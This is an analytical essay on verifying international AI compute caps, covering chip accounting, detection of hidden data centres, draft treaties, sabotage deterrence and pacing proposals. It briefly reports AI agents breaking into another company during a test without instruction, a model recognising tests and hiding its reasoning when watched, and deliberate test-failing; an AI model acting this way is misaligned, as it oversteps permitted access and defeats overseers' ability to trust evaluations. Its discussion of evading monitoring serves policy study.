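Inspectors would have to account for a little over 99% of chips under a cap of 10^27, and for all but one in 125,000 under a cap of 10^24. After half a century, the American plutonium accounts had a gap of 2.5%. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that come from a few factories, but nobody has shown that a worldwide count could get close to one in 125,000. Accounting might therefore be almost enough to enforce a high compute cap, but a low cap would also require a way to find the sites where missing chips were running.

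The present gap is much larger than 1%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, though they judged this figure rather than calculated it. They treat it as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster that large could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 180 days.

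Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the world's AI chips to specific buildings, although it limited its search to very large ones. Most of the rest are surely in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners would declare them if an agreement required it. The difficulty would be telling an owner who has forgotten some old servers from one who is hiding them.

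### The size of site that each method can find

Large numbers of missing chips are most dangerous when they work together, and a large cluster needs a lot of electricity and cooling. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey MIRI first published in 2024, Scher and Thiergart (2025) put the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), so the 200,000 chips in the example would need about 260 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well detection works as sites get smaller, a question earlier surveys had mostly left open. The table uses their findings for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them.

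| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | FLOP in 180 days | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | at least 100 MW | 6 × 10^26 | Very good, by several methods |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 6 × 10^25 | Good, mainly from satellite images |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 6 × 10^24 | Poor from outside; records and people may help |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 6 × 10^23 | No distinctive outward sign |

Satellites can detect data centres well down to about 10,000 chips, because a site of that size has unusually large cooling equipment for its building. A data centre with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At sites with fewer chips, the cooling equipment looks much like that of other businesses.

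The 10 MW threshold comes from a single computer program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and a program that found half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so the true limit could be somewhat lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods than outside researchers. However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if its owner actively tried to conceal it. They think concealment would be difficult at the upper end of that range, but say this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

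Electricity records can narrow the search for a hidden data centre, but they can't identify one on their own. A data centre draws much the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. At 10 MW, however, it resembles a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. At 0.1 MW, it is one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years, so a site that stayed just below 10 MW could do twice as much computing after that time as it can now.

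Inspectors can identify almost any site once they are inside, so the value of inspections depends on how many sites there are to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If inspectors visited 100 data centres a month without repeating any, they would see 600 in six months. That would cover every data centre above 10 MW on the low estimate and 45% on the high one, but only 2% to 6% of those above 0.1 MW. This assumes that the secret site is on the list of data centres, which it might not be if it doesn't look like one.

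Checking production and sales records is the only method that does not depend on the size of the site. If every chip has a serial number and every owner has to report, inspectors can detect that 300 chips are missing as readily as 300,000. They still have to find the missing chips, however, and the records are weakest for chips sold before anyone kept a register.

People can reveal a site of any size. Scher and Thiergart list spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors as human sources, and think gathering information from them could begin within a year. If one person in 1,000 exposes the project each year, the rate used earlier for a more open country, a project with 1,000 people would have about an 8% chance of exposure each month, and one with 50 people would have about a 0.4% chance. We don't know how many people a secret training run would need,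 but AI agents that can do more of the engineering will probably reduce the number.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) groups verification methods into on-chip, off-chip and personnel-based layers. The first two layers include security features in the chip, taps on a data centre's network connections and sensors that measure its activity. These can stop the owner of a declared site from misusing it, but they are of little use where inspectors don't know that a chip exists. For undeclared sites, inspectors have to rely more on the personnel-based layers, satellite images and records.

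Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each have a 10% chance of revealing a site in a given month, and their chances are independent, together they have a 27% chance. But a small site is hard to see from space, uses little power and employs few people, so all three methods are likely to work poorly against it.

For compute caps, this puts the dividing line near 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which a site with 10,000 chips could reach in six months. Inspectors could expect to find most violations above that line from outside the site. The 1,000-chip run, which would give its owner a lead under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, is well below it. Physical detection is therefore weakest under the low caps that make a small hidden run valuable. Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty with a few old warheads, but a warhead can sit in a bunker, while chips have to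 run for months to produce anything.

### Why time matters

If detection in one month is independent of detection in the others, the monthly chances of escape multiply, as they did for hidden items. A six-month run goes undetected 53% of the time if the monthly chance of detection is 10%, and 12% of the time if it is 30%.

| Monthly chance of detection | Escapes for 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
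|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 83% | 69% | 48% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 1% | almost 0% |

The columns for longer periods matter because a violator also needs time to assemble the chips and prepare the site. If this takes six months and inspectors are as likely to notice the preparations as the run, a 10% monthly chance of detection leaves the violator a 28% chance of finishing a six-month run undetected. Time also limits very small clusters. A site with 100 chips would need five years to complete a run that 1,000 chips could complete in six months. Even with a 3% monthly chance of detection, the violator would have only a 16% chance of going unnoticed for that long, and methods would have improved so much by then that the run would hardly be worth finishing.

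The assumption of independent months overstates inspectors' chances if some sites are harder to find than others. Suppose that half of all secret sites have a 20% chance of being found each month, and the other half are impossible to find. The average chance in the first month is still 10%, but 63% of the sites escape for six months instead of 53%, and just over 50% escape for two years instead of 8%. Inspectors would find most of the easy sites quickly and then find nothing more, which could look like success even though half of the sites were still hidden.

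There seem to be no published estimates of the monthly chance of detecting a hidden AI site. The smuggling study allows a very rough comparison. If Epoch AI is right that about 25% of diverted chips had been discovered, and the chips had been missing for a year on average, the monthly chance was about 2.4%. At that rate, 87% would go unnoticed for six months. Epoch's wider range of 10% to 80% discovered gives monthly chances from 1% to 13%, with 95% to 45% going unnoticed for six months. These figures concern shipments, which may be easier or harder to trace than a working data centre, and journalists and prosecutors had no right to inspect anything in China. An inspectorate with real powers should do better, but a monthly chance of 30% for a site with 1,000 chips would be far higher than anything on record.

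Finding the site before the run is finished may not be enough either, because training produces a usable model along the way. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a hidden run on 1,000 chips would match the best lawful one after about a month. On the scaling estimates used earlier, it would be about 5 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index after two months, 7 after three and 12 after six. A half-finished model would probably do slightly worse, because developers usually make the finest adjustments at the end. Even so, a violator caught halfway through would already have more than half of its lead, and would keep it unless inspectors secured every copy of the model as well as stopping the chips. To prevent any lead, inspectors would have to stop the run in its first month.

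## Draft AI agreements and their answers to a hidden run

Inspectors are unlikely to stop every hidden run in its first month, so an agreement also needs to deal with runs they find late or not at all. The strictest proposals would make unmonitored chips so scarce that a large hidden run would be very hard to carry out. Others rely on the threat of sabotage, or let lawful developers keep advancing slowly so that a violator has less to gain.

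### A very low cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would stop progress towards superintelligence. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might have to last for decades.

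The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Larger clusters must be kept at monitored sites. The last column shows how long 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take to reach each of the draft's limits.

| Limit | Rule | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval, monitoring and approved methods | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | The most anyone may add to a model that predates the agreement | 6 months |
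| 10^24 FLOP | The most anyone may use to train a new model | 5 years |

A small lawful cluster is far too slow to break the highest limit, but it could pass the lowest in under three weeks without anyone noticing. A violator could also link ten small clusters and reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The draft treats chips that share a workload as a single cluster even if they are in different places, but an inspector who visited one of the ten buildings would find only a lawful number of chips.

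Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a run on 1,000 hidden chips could otherwise give a violator a 12-point lead, but the draft would reduce that lead by letting the parties keep using their old models. If the violator used its 6 × 10^24 FLOP to improve DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and everyone else added the permitted 10^23 FLOP, its lead would be only about 3 points. This assumes that the extra training is as effective per operation as the original training. Reinforcement learning may be more effective, so the real lead could be larger.

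The parties would look for the run by combining chip records, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, most of which work poorly against small sites. They would also watch the people who have the skills for this research. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, so interviews could reach a good share.

An Executive Council would approve the surprise inspections. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would need consensus. As worded, this would let either country block an inspection of its own territory unless the council delegated the power. The draft's support for each country's efforts to monitor the other by its own means is intended to make up for this.

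Once the parties found a violation, they would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Under the draft, they would presume that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. This should make them more willing to respond, but it leaves little room for honest mistakes, such as one involving a few old servers.

The monitored chips create a separate danger of open breakout. A party that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and estimate that if the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they are optimistic that good verification and firm enforcement would be enough.

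Keeping chips also lets the other side respond quickly, but the two sides would have unequal computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. If both countries left the agreement and trained with all their computing, the United States' fivefold advantage would give it a lead of about 10 points. China would therefore have almost as much reason to fear an open American breakout as a secret run.

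The most intrusive part of the draft is its ban on much AI research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Without the ban, the parties would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about 5 chips after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same protection.

### Why a higher cap is not simply safer

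Under Wiesner's trade-off, parties could make up for weak inspection by keeping larger forces. A higher compute cap would likewise reduce what a party could gain from a hidden run, but it would also let everyone build more capable systems, which the agreement may be meant to prevent.

Let D be the FLOP needed to train a model that is dangerous to everyone, including its owner, and let H now be the largest run a party could hide. If H is below D, any cap between them works, because a hidden run gives the violator no lead and nobody may build a dangerous model. If H is above D, no cap solves both problems, because a cap above D permits dangerous models and a cap below D leaves the violator as the only party with one.

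Nobody knows how large D is. It also falls as methods improve, while the same hidden chips can still perform the same number of operations. The table assumes a purely illustrative starting value of 10^27 FLOP for D and shows how long D would take to fall to the size of a 180-day hidden run.

| Annual gain in efficiency | With 1,000 hidden chips | With 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 11 years | 6 years |
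| 3 times | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Better inspection can maintain the gap between H and D for a while, but only slower research can maintain it for decades. A nuclear ceiling does not have this problem, because the number of warheads needed to destroy a city does not fall every year.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because of this uncertainty, and because they expect a run of 10^24 FLOP to produce a much better model by the time any agreement takes effect. Their argument is reasonable, but a cap of 10^25 FLOP would leave the 1,000-chip run about 3 points behind lawful models instead of 12 points ahead. In 2026, developers were already selling models trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP. The higher cap would probably be better if the research ban worked. If the ban failed and methods improved threefold a year, the lower cap would delay dangerous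 lawful models by about two years.

A violator might also fear losing control of its own AI model. If it thinks that would be 20 times as bad as success would be good, and puts the chance at 5% or more, it has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. At 1%, cheating looks attractive. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-party race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with a similar result. Greater fear of catastrophe stops the trailing party from exploiting a pause, but cutting its chip supply does not.

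This kind of restraint works best on governments that already want the agreement. The government most tempted to cheat would be the least worried about losing control, so it is perhaps the worst one to have the only dangerous model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival could threaten their survival by either controlling a much more powerful AI or losing control of one. They would therefore disable a threatening project before it was finished. Expecting this, each would hesitate to start one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

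MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how attacks on a rival could escalate. A country could begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting the rival's model and, in extreme cases, destroy data centres or chip factories. If the threat of such attacks worked, countries would police themselves and nobody would have to carry it out. For this to be stable, each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it.

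MAIM does not need a treaty or an agreed cap, so a violation is any project that a rival considers a bid for dominance. The gain from a successful bid could be enormous, but it would probably take 100,000 chips or more, and intelligence agencies would have a very good chance of finding a project that large.

Small hidden runs are much harder to deter with sabotage. If a rival has a 10% chance each month of finding the 1,000-chip site, and its sabotage works 80% of the time, the violator still has a 62% chance of completing a six-month run. Sabotage therefore suits a world with high caps or none, where only very large projects are threatening. It is a poor way to enforce a low cap, because the runs that matter then are small enough to hide.

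A government could also attack the wrong site. Suppose that one suspicious site in 20 contains a secret run, and analysts judge 90% of sites correctly. When they conclude that a site contains a run, they are right only 32% of the time. Unlike a missile attack, a cyberattack on the wrong data centre might pass as ordinary crime.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race because deterrence slows both sides down. It also identifies a serious weakness in deterrence, which is that AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working. Only the threat of a missile attack would then remain, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. The country with the best AI would probably reach this point first, just when its rivals most wanted to stop it.

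*Superintelligence Strategy* answers in part that missiles are a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. This helps only while the lesser attacks still work. The stronger reply is that governments may sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, so a rule about which projects justify an attack might be safer than having each side guess. That seems right, but it is a better argument for negotiating red lines than for expecting the threat of attack to keep the peace.

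*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as precedents the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean ones. None of the target countries had nuclear weapons comparable to the attacker's, and Germany was already at war with the Allies. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The cases show that governments will use sabotage against weaker rivals, but give little evidence about how China or the United States would react to it.

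### A slower advance under inspection

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being told to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites this incident and the growing role of AI in AI research as his reasons for wanting to slow down. His proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) would let training continue but have companies take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to confirm that they do. Companies in democratic countries would also agree to limit the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

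Amodei developed the plan that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for laws that include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new leading model may help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work.

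Suppose a company skips a 90-day wait to use a new model that is 5 points better than its old one, and each point raises research productivity by 9%, near the top of the estimates discussed earlier. In those 90 days, the company would do research that would take about 138 days with the old model. It would gain 48 days, or about 2 points at the recent rate of progress. Skipping four waits would gain about 7 points. But if the new model tripled the speed of research, skipping just one wait would gain six months.

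This kind of cheating can take place in a lawful data centre, so it needs no hidden chips. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks from outside just like one where a model is answering questions about recipes. It adds that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. This problem applies strongly to a limit on the rate of self-improvement, which nobody knows how to measure. A waiting period is easier to check, because evaluators inside the company could examine records of which model did which work.

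Amodei's evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, so they might well notice a second model or a missing record, but they could not detect a secret government project that never let them in. In Liron Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, whose company advises the US government on AI risk, says he thinks nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which says that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress and asks the US government to support work on them.

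If one company cheated, its rivals could respond quickly because their own models would be only a few months behind. The easiest response would be to skip the wait too, which would restore the balance by ending the slowdown. OpenAI's safety rules already allow a similar response. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), the company has reserved the right since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

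The plan also depends on the American lead over China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep that lead "as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If China did not slow down, the United States could delay its progress by only that long before China caught up, though the delay might be somewhat longer if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he also wants tighter chip controls and protection against copying.

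US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen that November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, but Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

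The biggest disagreement between Amodei and MIRI is about D. If careful companies can make very capable models safe, a violator gains only a modest lead over rivals that comply, and slow progress is a good answer to cheating. If they cannot, slower progress only delays the same danger a little for everyone. Amodei believes safe development is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

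### The search for a survivable force

A country with missile submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it is still protected if it discovers a violation late. Sabotage, by contrast, has to stop the violator before the model is finished, or at least before the violator copies it to other sites. A government that waits for better evidence may lose its chance to intervene, so the pressure to act early resembles the pressure for a first strike.

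The main parties' existing nuclear weapons may be the nearest thing to a survivable force. A 12-point lead in AI would not by itself let a violator sink submarines, and a violator that tried to coerce the United States or China would still face nuclear retaliation. This protection would weaken if the hidden model helped its owner track submarines or disable their communications. It also does little for countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, and it would not deter an AI that had escaped its owner's control unless the AI happened to be trying to avoid the same outcomes as a government.

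The parties could also jointly hold a system more capable than any they may train alone. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. In principle, the parties could use a joint system to find a violator's weaknesses or repair the damage the violator caused. Suppose they trained one with 10^25 FLOP and then left it unchanged. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a hidden run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP could match it about six months later. The parties would therefore have to keep improving the joint system, which might eventually become as dangerous as the models it was meant to guard against.

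They would also have to decide who could use it. If both the United States and China had to agree, a violator could veto its use. If either could use it alone, that country could readily use it to break out of the agreement. Keeping copies in several countries might avoid both problems, but each additional copy would increase the risk of theft. Fetter's plan for monitored weapon components has similar problems, although components cannot be copied as quickly.

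Building defences in advance is more promising for some threats. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. Lawful developers could run far more copies of their models than a violator with 1,000 chips, and use them to look for flaws in important software. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage until everyone has installed the fixes.

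Repairing software flaws is also a less reliable defence than putting missiles on submarines. A country that loses 95 of its 100 missiles may still be able to retaliate with the other five, but if defenders repair 95 of 100 serious flaws, an attacker may need only one of those left. Separate backup systems, such as power stations that can run without an outside network and hospitals that can use paper records, would do better because a country can get through an attack if enough of them still work. In that respect they would resemble a survivable force more than perfect software would. They would limit the damage from a hidden model but would not take away its owner's lead.

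### Compute caps and capability caps

A capability cap would directly address the problem of improving training methods, because a ban on models that can design a dangerous virus still applies when such models become cheaper to train. It would also allow large but harmless models.

A test shows what a model can do only after someone has trained it, though inspectors could test partly trained versions during the run. If they tested each time the computing used grew by a quarter, a model would typically improve by about 1.5 points between tests. Tests that frequent may catch gradual improvements, but they could miss a dangerous ability that appears suddenly.

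Models may also behave differently during tests. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If it had an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, it would almost certainly miss several out of ten. But a model that recognises one test may recognise every test of the same kind, so repeating similar tests might add very little. A developer that wanted to cheat could also train its model to fail the tests.

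The greatest difficulty is that inspectors can test only the models they know about. A developer could train two models in a declared data centre and show them the weaker one. The stronger model could be stored as a file on a single drive. At two bytes per weight, a model with 640 billion weights takes up 1,280 gigabytes. It would also just fit in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. If memory were not a constraint, those chips could run about 320 copies of a model like V4-Pro.

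Compute caps are more useful than capability tests against a hidden run, because training requires many chips for a long time and inspectors can look for the chips. Capability tests are more useful for declared models. An agreement could use both by requiring tests for every large declared run and keeping undeclared clusters small. If methods kept improving, the parties would have to lower the compute cap regularly, and they could use test results from declared models to decide by how much.
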